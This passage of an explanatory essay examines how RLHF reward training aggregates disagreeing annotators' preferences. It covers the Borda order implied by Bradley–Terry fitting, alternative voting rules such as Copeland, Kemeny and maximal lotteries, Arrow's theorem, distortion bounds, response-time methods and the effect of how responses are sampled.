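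Suppose 80% of users are high-income and each loses 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while each low-income user gains 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user on average. But only 20% of users prefer it, so its fitted reward is 1.39 below that of the other content. This difference would be the same whether each low-income user gained 2 units or 2,000.

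Noise in people's choices helps a little here, because people make fewer mistakes about things that matter more to them. If every user follows the Bradley–Terry model, high-income users choose the grant information by mistake 27% of the time, while low-income users almost always choose it. The overall share choosing it rises to 41.5%, and the reward gap shrinks to 0.34. A larger benefit to low-income users can hardly raise the share further, because they already choose the grant information almost every time.

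Giving strong preferences their full weight can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A percentile limits how much any one person can affect the result. That limit is a fault if the strong preferences come from need, but not if they come from fanaticism.

### When the Borda order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if two conditions hold. First, the gap between u(a, z) and the average utility of a must be drawn independently from the same distribution for each response a. Second, small differences in average utility must be able to affect which response people choose. The second condition is mild, and bell-shaped noise satisfies it.

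The condition is plausible when the hidden context is carelessness. If annotators misjudge every response by a random amount of about the same size, the response with the highest average still wins most often. The condition is much less plausible when people want different things. In the grant example, the deviations are +16.8 for low-income users and −4.2 for everyone else, while the alternative content has no deviations if everyone values it equally. Independence can also fail, since someone who likes one long answer will probably like other long answers.

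The Borda order can depart from average utility even when the majority is right about every pair, so the problem is not limited to a majority outvoting a needier minority, as in the grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with three responses. Response K has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the other 40%. Response L has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the remaining 10%, all of whom get 0 from K. Response M has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6 for K, 2.8 for L and 2 for M. Majorities agree with that order on every pair, since 60% prefer K to L, 60% prefer K to M and 90% prefer L to M. But the Borda scores against the other two responses are 0.60 for K and 0.65 for L, so training puts L first.

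A simulation by the same researchers confirmed that trained rewards follow the Borda score when the two orders differ. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal chances. Average utility therefore equals the option's number and is highest at 1. The percentile formula gives an option just below 0.8 a Borda score of almost 0.9, but it gives the option at 1 only 0.55, the same as an option worth 0.45. The learned rewards were close to the Borda scores and differed from the averages.

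In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Training ranks medium summaries first, even though their average utility is 1 and that of both long and short summaries is 4/3. The margin depends heavily on how people make mistakes. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues assume, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons and their reward is about 0.013 higher than the others'. If people never make mistakes, medium summaries win two thirds of their comparisons and the reward gap is 0.69.

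The same researchers looked for this pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party favoured each of four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. This result is modest evidence about real disagreement, because the researchers selected the question and inferred the utilities from an assumed model of choice. All these cases use stipulated or estimated utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone cannot, in general, reveal average utility.

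### A statistical choice that became a voting rule

None of the usual reasons for adopting the Bradley–Terry model is about fairness between people who disagree. Hamilton and colleagues list about two dozen justifications for it, from psychology, statistical physics, sport and elsewhere. Ernst Zermelo first used the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players.

One justification for the Bradley–Terry model is that it is the only model in which a player's total number of wins contains all the information in the results about that player's strength. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves each player with the same number of wins. If this property holds, the reversed results must therefore be as probable as the original ones. The log-odds around the loop must then sum to zero, which is the condition that Xing's test checks.

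The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived by requiring each player's expected wins to equal their actual wins, then choosing the probabilities that maximise entropy and so assume as little else as possible. That requirement on wins is why the model produces the Borda order when every pair meets equally often.

These are good reasons to use win totals for chess players with a fixed strength. They also hold for annotators who share one reward and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise, because the Borda order is then the order of their shared reward. But if annotators want different things, there is no shared reward to estimate, and using win totals is a decision about whose preferences prevail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the model's logistic formula, calling it a social-choice assumption once annotators differ. An and Du (2026) note in *Open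 Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training can implement the Borda count even when its designers intend to stay neutral about how to aggregate preferences.

This weakens the claim that the data alone fix the target. In the three-response example, the votes show that 55% of people prefer A to B and that everyone prefers B to C. Ranking B above A also requires a decision to compare responses by total wins, which the designers made when they chose the logistic loss.

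## Do other aggregation rules give a different target from the same data?

Several established voting rules would rank A first on the same votes. In the running example, 55% of annotators rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A, and standard training ranks B first because B has the highest Borda score. A simple majority vote on first choices, for example, would rank A first.

The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats in a majority vote. A beats both others, B beats only C, and C beats neither, so the order is A, B, C. The size of a majority makes no difference, so A's 55% win over B counts as much as B's unanimous win over C.

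The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. The ranking A, B, C contradicts the smaller group, 45% of people, on two pairs, which averages 0.90 judgements per person. The order from standard training, B, A, C, contradicts 55% of people about A and B and 45% about A and C, which averages 1.00. The other four rankings contradict more judgements than either of these, so the Kemeny rule also puts A first.

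A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses instead of a ranking. If we draw one response from it and another from any other distribution, a random annotator is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so the lottery here always selects A.

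These rules can also disagree with one another when there is no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the majority preferences must then form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%.

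| Rule | The running example | The cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of first choices | A | No winner |
| Borda (standard training) | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Copeland | A, B, C | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | Always A | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Maximin over groups | A 33%, B 67% | 33% each |
| Population-proportional | A 55%, B 45% | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |

(The maximin row assumes that everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. The rows with percentages ignore any penalty for drifting from a reference policy.)

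Cycles may be common. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses can coexist with a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't necessarily affect which response comes first.

### Turning a voting rule into a loss

Kemeny's rule is awkward to train with, because the number of contradictions jumps whenever two rewards change places and is flat everywhere else. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, smooth out the jump. If d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, each comparison contributes

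$$\sigma(-d/\tau)$$

This loss is close to 0 when the rewards agree with the annotator and close to 1 when they don't. When the rewards contradict an annotator, the logistic loss keeps growing as the gap between them widens, but this loss never exceeds 1. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks towards zero, the best-fitting rewards approach a Kemeny ranking, or the closest approximation the model can represent. They don't show that training would find those rewards. The loss is also nearly flat for pairs that the rewards put in the wrong order by a wide margin, so training could get stuck.

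Their loss for Copeland is

$$-\tanh\big[k\big(\sigma(d/\tau)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$$

The first term levels off, so widening an already large gap barely improves the loss, and the second term keeps the rewards finite. The proofs for this loss establish less than its name suggests. One shows that, when a pair is considered alone, the fitted gap favors the option most annotators prefer, which is also true of the logistic loss. Another shows that a score computed from the fitted rewards counts wins according to those rewards, rather than wins by a majority of annotators.

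When the loss is summed over all pairs, the resulting ranking depends on λ. When λ is close to zero, the first term takes one value for each judgement that matches the ranking and the opposite value for each one that contradicts it, so the minimum is Kemeny's ranking. In the cycle above, this ranking puts A first, whereas Copeland gives a tie. When λ is large, the gaps are small and the first term is almost a straight line, so the fit gives the Borda order. In the running example, changing λ, which looks like an ordinary regularisation setting, can therefore move first place from B to A.

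An and colleagues tested the Kemeny and Copeland losses on simulated votes over five to nine responses, fitting one free reward for each response rather than training a language model. When they mixed voters with different preferences, standard training often missed the Condorcet winner. The Kemeny loss always found it, and the Copeland loss found it when the majorities were stable.

### Nash learning produces a policy and no reward

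Maximal lotteries have a closer link to existing training methods. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. The policy then plays a game against a rival policy, in which each tries to produce the response that people prefer:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

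The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this solution is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. The method never gives a response its own score, so its target is a policy rather than a reward function, and unlimited data would determine that policy.

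Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons of three colours. The preferences matched the running example, but with a 60–40 split. Standard training put almost all the probability on the colour in B's position, while a Nash-style method put almost all of it on the colour in A's position. When the researchers removed the third colour from the data, standard training switched to A's colour. In an evenly balanced cycle, the Nash-style policy chose each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrary colour. This is good evidence that the theory describes real training runs, at least when the answers are single words and the annotators are simulated.

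Maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity, the requirement that moving a response up in people's rankings never hurts it. Suppose 40% rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, 15% rank C over A over B, and 10% rank C over B over A. The maximal lottery gives B a probability of 25%. If the 10% move B up to first place, B's probability falls to 20%, because B's bigger win over C mainly helps A, which loses to C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity. Borda satisfies the requirement.

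In practice, Nash learning also penalizes drift from a reference policy. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), the usual penalty preserves some of the lottery's guarantees, but other penalties may not.

### Rules that give weight to groups

The rules so far can leave 45% of people with nothing. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training on a single reward must serve a group less well than it could have been served, and that the shortfall grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In the paper's demonstration with film reviews, most simulated annotators wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote positive text and ignored length.

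MaxMin-RLHF instead fits a separate reward for each group and trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. It infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward. The paper reports better results for the worst-off group than existing methods achieve, on GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B.

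In the running example, maximin gives B two thirds of the time and A one third, and would do so even if the split were 99–1. The result also depends on comparing rewards between groups, which preference data alone doesn't support because it determines each group's reward only up to a constant. Adding 1 to every reward in the larger group makes the smaller group always worst off, so the policy gives B every time.

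Kim and colleagues aim instead for a policy that gives each response with probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise tallies don't always determine those shares. If half of people rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A, every pair splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. If half rank B over A over C and the other half rank C over A over B, every pair still splits evenly, but half of people rank B first.

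The tallies do set a ceiling on the share of people who rank a response first. Those people prefer it to every rival, so their share can't exceed the lowest share the response gets in any pairwise comparison. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this ceiling. In the running example, the ceilings are 55%, 45% and 0%, which match the true shares. In the evenly split cases, each ceiling is 50%, so the policy gives each response a third of the time, including the one that nobody ranks first.

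The researchers tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional policy's choice beat a random film 59.9% of the time, against 77.8% for standard training and 77.1% for Nash learning. Standard training scores highest almost by definition, since it maximises the Borda score, which measures success against random rivals. But both higher-scoring methods gave no probability to some people's favourite film, while the proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its fair share. When the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on more realistic prompts, the differences were much smaller, which they attribute partly to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the answers.

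### What the axioms and Arrow's theorem imply

Social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are properties a good rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applied two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can do so. A third axiom, Condorcet consistency, requires any Condorcet winner to come first.

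All the rules in the table that handle every case satisfy Pareto optimality, if one reads it for policies as giving no probability to a response that everyone ranks below another. Copeland and Kemeny also satisfy both majority axioms. Maximal lotteries satisfy Condorcet consistency but give no ranking to test against the other. Borda fails both majority axioms in the running example. Maximin and the proportional rule fail Condorcet consistency, and Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy it while also guaranteeing every group some fraction of its share. (These results let each response have any reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that training can violate even Pareto optimality when the function class is limited.)

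Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, explains why no ranking rule has every desirable property. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Such a rule must copy one person's ranking if it satisfies both Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that its order for each pair depends only on how people rank that pair.

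A reward model ranks everything it scores, so the rule used to train it has to violate one of Arrow's conditions. Standard training violates independence. A's reward is 0.20 higher than B's if annotators compare only those two, but adding C to the comparisons puts B ahead by 0.53, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Copeland and Kemeny can also violate independence, but only when majorities are tied or form a cycle. Otherwise they follow the majority on each pair, whatever else people compare. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions. This is possible because maximal lotteries don't have to produce a ranking.

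The theorem applies only loosely to reward models. Dai and Fleisig point out that elections have a fixed list of candidates and usually a full ballot from each voter. A reward model must instead score an open-ended set of responses that nobody has judged, using a few comparisons from a sample of people. Tiny differences in reward also may not matter, so they restate the axioms with a margin and extend them to unseen responses. Their version of Condorcet consistency is a different requirement because it replaces the majority with an average of people's rewards. The Pell Grant information, which 20% of users wanted badly and 80% mildly disliked, would pass their test but lose any majority vote.

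An and Du also treat Arrow's theorem as suggestive for reward learning, not as directly settling anything. That seems right, but even without the theorem, we have to choose a rule in the running example.

### When ordinary training follows the majority

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it fails the majority axioms. They answer that developers usually buy only one label for each pair. Each response then wins either all or none of its recorded comparisons with a given rival, so its Borda score is the fraction of rivals it beats. The Copeland rule ranks responses the same way. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard training on such data satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

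This is compatible with the Borda theorem, because Borda and Copeland coincide when every recorded share is 0% or 100%. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair in the running example. A wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, B comes first 45% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 25%. Training therefore matches the majorities in the dataset but often misses the majority in the population. If the dataset contains many similar prompts that the model can't distinguish, the model fits the average of their labels and recovers the population's Borda order, with B first.

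Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, a by-product of labelling costs. For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose replacing the labels with a single one that records the majority's choice:

$$-\sum_{i \neq j}\mathbf{1}\big[P(y_i \succ y_j) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\,\log\sigma\big(r(y_i)-r(y_j)\big)$$

The bracket equals 1 if most annotators prefer response i to response j, and 0 otherwise. The loss is still logistic, so training matches predicted win totals to actual ones, which now count majority wins. When annotators have complete rankings, the rewards provably follow the Copeland order and satisfy all three axioms. This is a simpler way to get the Copeland order than using a new loss function.

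Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes before training, and say that this produces the Copeland rule. With small panels, it may not. If a new three-person panel judges each pair, the panels pick A over B 57% of the time, but B still has the higher Borda score across many panels. To overtake B, A needs to win more than two thirds of its panel votes, which requires panels of at least 19 people. The target therefore moves gradually from Borda towards Copeland as panels grow, and with three-person panels it is much closer to Borda.

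### When the rule makes no difference

If everyone has the same ranking and never makes mistakes, all these rules put the same response first.

Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries also agree when there are only two responses, and when people share one reward and differ only by Bradley–Terry noise. In the second case, majorities and Borda scores both follow the shared reward. A developer who believes annotators disagree only because of such noise can therefore choose among these rules on practical grounds, such as ease of training.

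The aggregation rule can still matter with other kinds of errors. In Xing's example of limited attention, standard training wrongly put B first, but Copeland and Kemeny would recover the correct order, A, B, C, from the same choices.

The proportional rule differs from the others even when judgements disagree only because of Bradley–Terry noise. If 70% of judgements favour A over B, the policy outputs B 30% of the time. That is fair if 30% of people really want B, but if everyone prefers A and sometimes makes mistakes, the policy reproduces those mistakes.

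## Can any rule recover what is best for people on average?

One way to choose between these rules is by whether they pick the response with the highest average utility, but no rule always does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm, even with unlimited pooled comparisons, will rank responses differently from average utility for some population.

The running example shows why, because we can fill in the utilities behind the two groups' rankings in more than one way.

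| | Larger group (55%) | Smaller group (45%) | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | B 1, C 0.9, A 0 | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.405 |
| Second population | A 1, B 0.05, C 0 | B 1, C 0.97, A 0.95 | 0.978 | 0.478 | 0.437 |

B is best in the first population because the larger group hardly minds getting B instead of A, while A is best in the second because the smaller group hardly minds getting A instead of B. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so any algorithm must treat them alike. Standard training picks B and loses about half of the best achievable average in the second population. Copeland and Kemeny pick A and lose 42% of the best achievable average in the first. A policy that gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, as the population-proportional rule does, gets 77% of the best achievable average in both populations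 but is not optimal in either.

The original proof needs only two responses. The first is worth 0 to everybody. The second is worth either 3 to half of people and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. The vote is a tie in both cases, but the average value of the second response is 1 in one case and −1 in the other.

Because everyone answers without error, a developer couldn't tell the two populations apart even by knowing each annotator's name and complete ranking, so pooling is not the cause here.

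### How much noisy choices reveal

Real annotators do make errors, and, as with a single annotator, the errors carry information about strength of preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by giving each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assuming that they choose x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how reliably choices follow utilities (it is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for drift). At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but picks a response worth only 0.1 more than the alternative in 62%.

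In the running example, this noise is enough to make the two populations distinguishable. At β = 5, A wins 35% of its comparisons with B in the first population and 74% in the second, and standard training ranks the better response first in both.

People's choices between responses are not enough in general to determine which response is best on average. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility gap, its share of wins would reveal its average advantage. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other curve, two populations can have the same win shares but different average utilities. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. At β = 5, a gap of 1 raises the chance of a win 49 percentage points above one half, and a gap of 0.1 raises it 12 points. One person with a gap of 1 therefore affects the win share about as much as four people with a gap of 0.1, but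 would count as much as ten of them in an average of utilities.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity called distortion, which social choice theorists had already used for voting rules:

$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}}$$

The ratio assumes unlimited comparisons, and a perfect method would have a distortion of 1. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

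$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. For some population, then, every method risks achieving only about 40% of the possible average.

The proof uses an example in which one response is better on average than all the others, but pairwise comparisons can't identify it. Let β be 5, and suppose about 2.5% of people value this special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits evenly. In pairs that include the special response, the minority's strong preference for it exactly offsets the majority's weak preference against it, and in all other pairs everyone is indifferent. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, and the others have about 0.01. But a developer who sees only even splits has to guess which response is special,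 and with many responses the guess will nearly always be wrong.

When each person supplies two or more comparisons, a method could look for patterns in that person's answers. But the bound still applies to any method that gives at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such methods.

### Standard training and Nash learning

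Nash learning's distortion exactly equals the lower bound because the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the best average utility. Because the logistic curve bends, that policy's average utility can still be higher than the Nash policy's, but by a factor of at most 2.5.

Standard training scores both its winner and the truly best response by how they do against a typical response, instead of comparing the two directly, so the same factor can enter twice. Gölz and colleagues therefore prove an upper limit on its distortion equal to the square of the lower bound, or 6.4 at β = 5. When β is large, standard training's distortion is at least about β, and Nash learning's is about half β.

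These are worst cases, and the guarantee for Nash learning isn't bad. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which a user chooses a worst response over a best one 1% of the time. Nash learning's worst-case distortion is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable.

Standard training does worse under the usual limit on drift from a reference policy. Suppose β = 5 and 97.5% of people value response D at 0.2, E at 0 and F at 1, while the other 2.5% value E at 1 and both D and F at 0. F wins almost all its comparisons, but because of the smaller group it loses slightly more often to E (3.1% of the time) than to D (3.0%). If nearly all the comparisons involve F, training gives E a higher reward than D, although D is worth almost eight times as much on average.

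This does no harm if the policy can produce F. But if the reference policy almost never produces F, the limit on drift leaves only D and E, and the policy produces E. In a similar example with β = 10, the ratio can exceed 600. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio can grow exponentially with β, whereas Nash learning keeps its guarantee under any limit on drift.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and the responses that the reference policy produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* focuses on this mismatch, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". In a workshop version, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues revisit the exponential result for training with clipped rewards. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when both sets of responses come from the same distribution. The exponential result is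 therefore more a warning about mismatched data than a prediction for every reward model.

Gölz and colleagues prove that standard training's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, when developers choose the second response in a pair partly on the basis of the first. This can happen with a long chain of responses in which annotators almost always compare neighbours. Suppose β is 5 and ten equal groups value the first response at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The bottom eight groups each value the second response 0.1 more than the first, and the top two groups value it at 0. Average utility falls from 0.45 to 0.36, but the second response still wins 50.1% of the comparisons, because eight groups' mild preference for it slightly outweighs two groups' strong preference against it.

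Training sets each reward mainly by comparing a response with its neighbours, so rewards can rise all the way along such a chain while average utility falls. If the steps are small enough and the chain is long enough, average utility can fall by any factor. If developers drew the two responses independently, every response would be compared with the same mix of others, and the losses couldn't build up this way. Nash learning avoids the problem because it uses the result for each pair directly, including the rare comparisons between the two ends of the chain.

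### Asking each person for more

Pooled comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. The easiest way to start collecting that information is to record which answers came from the same person. Suppose a pair of responses splits people evenly. Either everyone is indifferent, or half of people strongly prefer each response. If developers ask everyone the same question twice, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences almost never will. With enough repetition, a Bradley–Terry fit to each person's answers recovers the differences between the utilities that person assigns to the responses, and developers can average these differences across people.

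Repeating a question doesn't help with people who never make errors, but asking about gambles does. In the first population above, someone in the larger group would give up B for a gamble between A and C only if the chance of A was above 90%. In the second population, a chance above 5% would be enough. Halpern and colleagues also describe work in which asking for the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, reveals essentially the whole pattern of preferences under suitable conditions.

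*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single comparison from each person can sometimes be enough to recover what is best for people on average. The paper represents each response by a list of d numerical features, such as a language model's internal representation of the text. A person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θ that differ from person to person. The paper assumes that every person's θ has length 1 and that developers can construct pairs of responses whose features differ in any direction q.

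A short calculation shows why one comparison each then suffices. Pick q at random, with all directions equally likely. A person prefers the first response when θ·q is positive, and the directions for which that happens form the half of the sphere centred on θ. Their average therefore points along θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,q\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\theta\cdot q\ge 0\}\,\big]=c_d\,\theta$$

The constant c_d is the same for everyone, so if each comparison comes from a new person, averaging gives c_d times the population's average θ. That average θ determines the average utility of every response.

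This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem allows any utilities. Comparisons among only A, B and C can't show how a person trades one feature against another, but comparisons between pairs that differ in every direction reveal the relative sizes of the weights, even if people never make errors. But real preferences may not be linear in any available features, and developers may struggle to write two responses that differ in exactly the direction they want.

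One comparison per person still can't show how unequally a response benefits people. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a designer who cares about equality would choose the first. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, or one that also records whether the preference is strong, are enough to identify the full distribution of θ, which lets a designer take equality into account.

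Developers could also ask people directly how strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people report their utilities as numbers and a model learns to predict them with the smallest squared error, the model converges to average utility. This follows because the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance from them. The proof assumes that the reported numbers are the utilities themselves, which is a strong assumption to make about a rating scale.

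The training method matters even with better data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Shirali and colleagues that, when people's preferences differ, direct methods such as DPO face a trade-off between consistency, which means reaching the right answer with unlimited data, and using data efficiently.

### Response times

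Echenique and colleagues propose using the time an annotator takes to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence about two responses accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better one at a speed v, equal to the difference in their utilities. The person decides when the total reaches b in either direction. The probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), which has the same form as in Bradley–Terry. The model also predicts that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference.

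That prediction breaks the tie in the worst case above. The 2.5% who love the special response would choose between it and another response about 2.5 times as fast, on average, as the nearly indifferent majority.

Their method multiplies each choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long the person took to choose. Exactly one smooth weighting function makes the average of these weighted choices equal the population's mean utility difference, whatever the mix of preferences. The function depends on b, which the researchers estimate from the fastest answers. With one anonymous choice per person, unlimited data and utilities that are linear in known features, the method's distortion is 1.

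In simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate fits to each person, using a similarity measure on which 1 is perfect. Response times raised the score from about 0.993 to 0.998. That is a real improvement, but the score was already close to 1 without them, and choosing between two sums of money takes much less reading than choosing between two essays.

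The method can correct for a fixed reading time, but not yet for one that varies unpredictably. It also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, and so has the same b. If people differ, the estimate of b converges to the least cautious person's value, which Echenique and colleagues acknowledge can cause errors. *ResponseRank* (2025) assumes less. It learns preference strength only from the order of response times within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, so it doesn't automatically treat a slow reader as caring less.

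### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Knowing how strongly each person prefers A to B, relative to that person's other preferences, is still not enough to compute an average. The numbers also need a common unit. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by ten, that person makes the same choices between responses and between gambles, but has ten times the influence on the average. (Adding a constant to someone's utilities is harmless, since it raises the average of every response equally.)

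Each method above assumes a common unit for comparing people's utilities. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights a length of 1. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, but choices alone can't confirm that assumption. A utility gap of 0.2 with β = 10 produces the same 88% preference as a gap of 0.4 with β = 5, so someone who chooses consistently might care a lot or just be careful.

Response times don't remove this ambiguity. If we double a person's drift, boundary and random noise together, neither the choices nor the times change. Echenique and colleagues fix the noise at 1 for everyone, so their method measures how strongly people care in units of each person's own noise. They cite a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that average utility can emerge as a criterion once utilities are comparable between people, which Arrow's theorem does not allow for. Response times help measure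 how strongly each person cares, but these measurements are comparable between people only because Echenique and colleagues assume equal noise.

The choice of utility scale can change which option is best on average. On the scale used in the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant is best because low-income users have far more at stake. Another common scale assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. With only two options, each option's average utility then equals its share of the vote, and mentioning the grant loses by 80% to 20%. This scale gives everyone an equal say, whereas the first gives more weight to people with more at stake. Both are recognisable ethical positions, and every user would make the same choices whichever scale the designers adopted.

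Designers don't always need a precise scale, though. In the first of the two populations that opened this section, B stays best unless each unit of utility in the larger group counts for more than eight units in the smaller one. In the second, A stays best unless a unit in the smaller group counts for more than 23 in the larger. In either case, a rough judgement of how the groups' units compare would be enough, provided the designers knew how strongly people in each group preferred one response to another.

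## Does the target depend on which responses are compared?

Standard training can rank the same responses differently when the mix of pairs shown to annotators changes, even if the annotators and the loss stay the same. In the running example, 55% of annotators rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A. Training ranks B first if annotators compare every pair equally often, but ranks A above B if they never see C.

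### How much C it takes

Suppose developers draw both responses in a comparison independently from the same distribution, as happens when they sample a model twice. As Halpern and colleagues set out, the fitted rewards then rank responses by a weighted Borda score, which is the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn one. (A response drawn against itself counts as half a win.) If A, B and C make up shares a, b and c of the draws, the scores of A and B are

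$$\text{Borda}(A) = 0.5a + 0.55b + 0.55c, \qquad \text{Borda}(B) = 0.45a + 0.5b + c$$

The shares add up to 1, so B's lead over A is

$$-0.05(a+b) + 0.45c = 0.5c - 0.05$$

B therefore overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the draws. How the other draws are split between A and B does not affect the order. The table shows the fitted rewards for an even split.

| Share of draws that are C | First place | Lead in reward between A and B |
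|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | 0.20 |
| 5% | A | 0.10 |
| 10% | Tie | 0 |
| 20% | B | 0.21 |
| 33% | B | 0.53 |
| 50% | B | 1.00 |

C comes last in every row where it appears. It matters only because everyone prefers B to C while 55% prefer A to C, so comparisons with C help B more than they help A.

The effect can be much larger with more responses. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for any number of responses above two, there is a set of preferences with a consistent majority order for which the majority's favourite can be ranked anywhere except last, depending on how responses are drawn. The proof is for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss and scores each response directly by its weighted Borda score. They also prove that if a Condorcet winner exists, some choice of draws puts it first, usually one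 that favours the better responses. In the running example, any distribution with less than 10% C does this. But developers would need to know a good deal about people's preferences before they could choose such a distribution.

All this assumes that the two responses are drawn independently. When the second depends on the first, the reward model may no longer rank responses by their weighted Borda scores, and the loss of average utility can be unlimited, as Gölz and colleagues show.

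### Why a perfect fit removes the dependence

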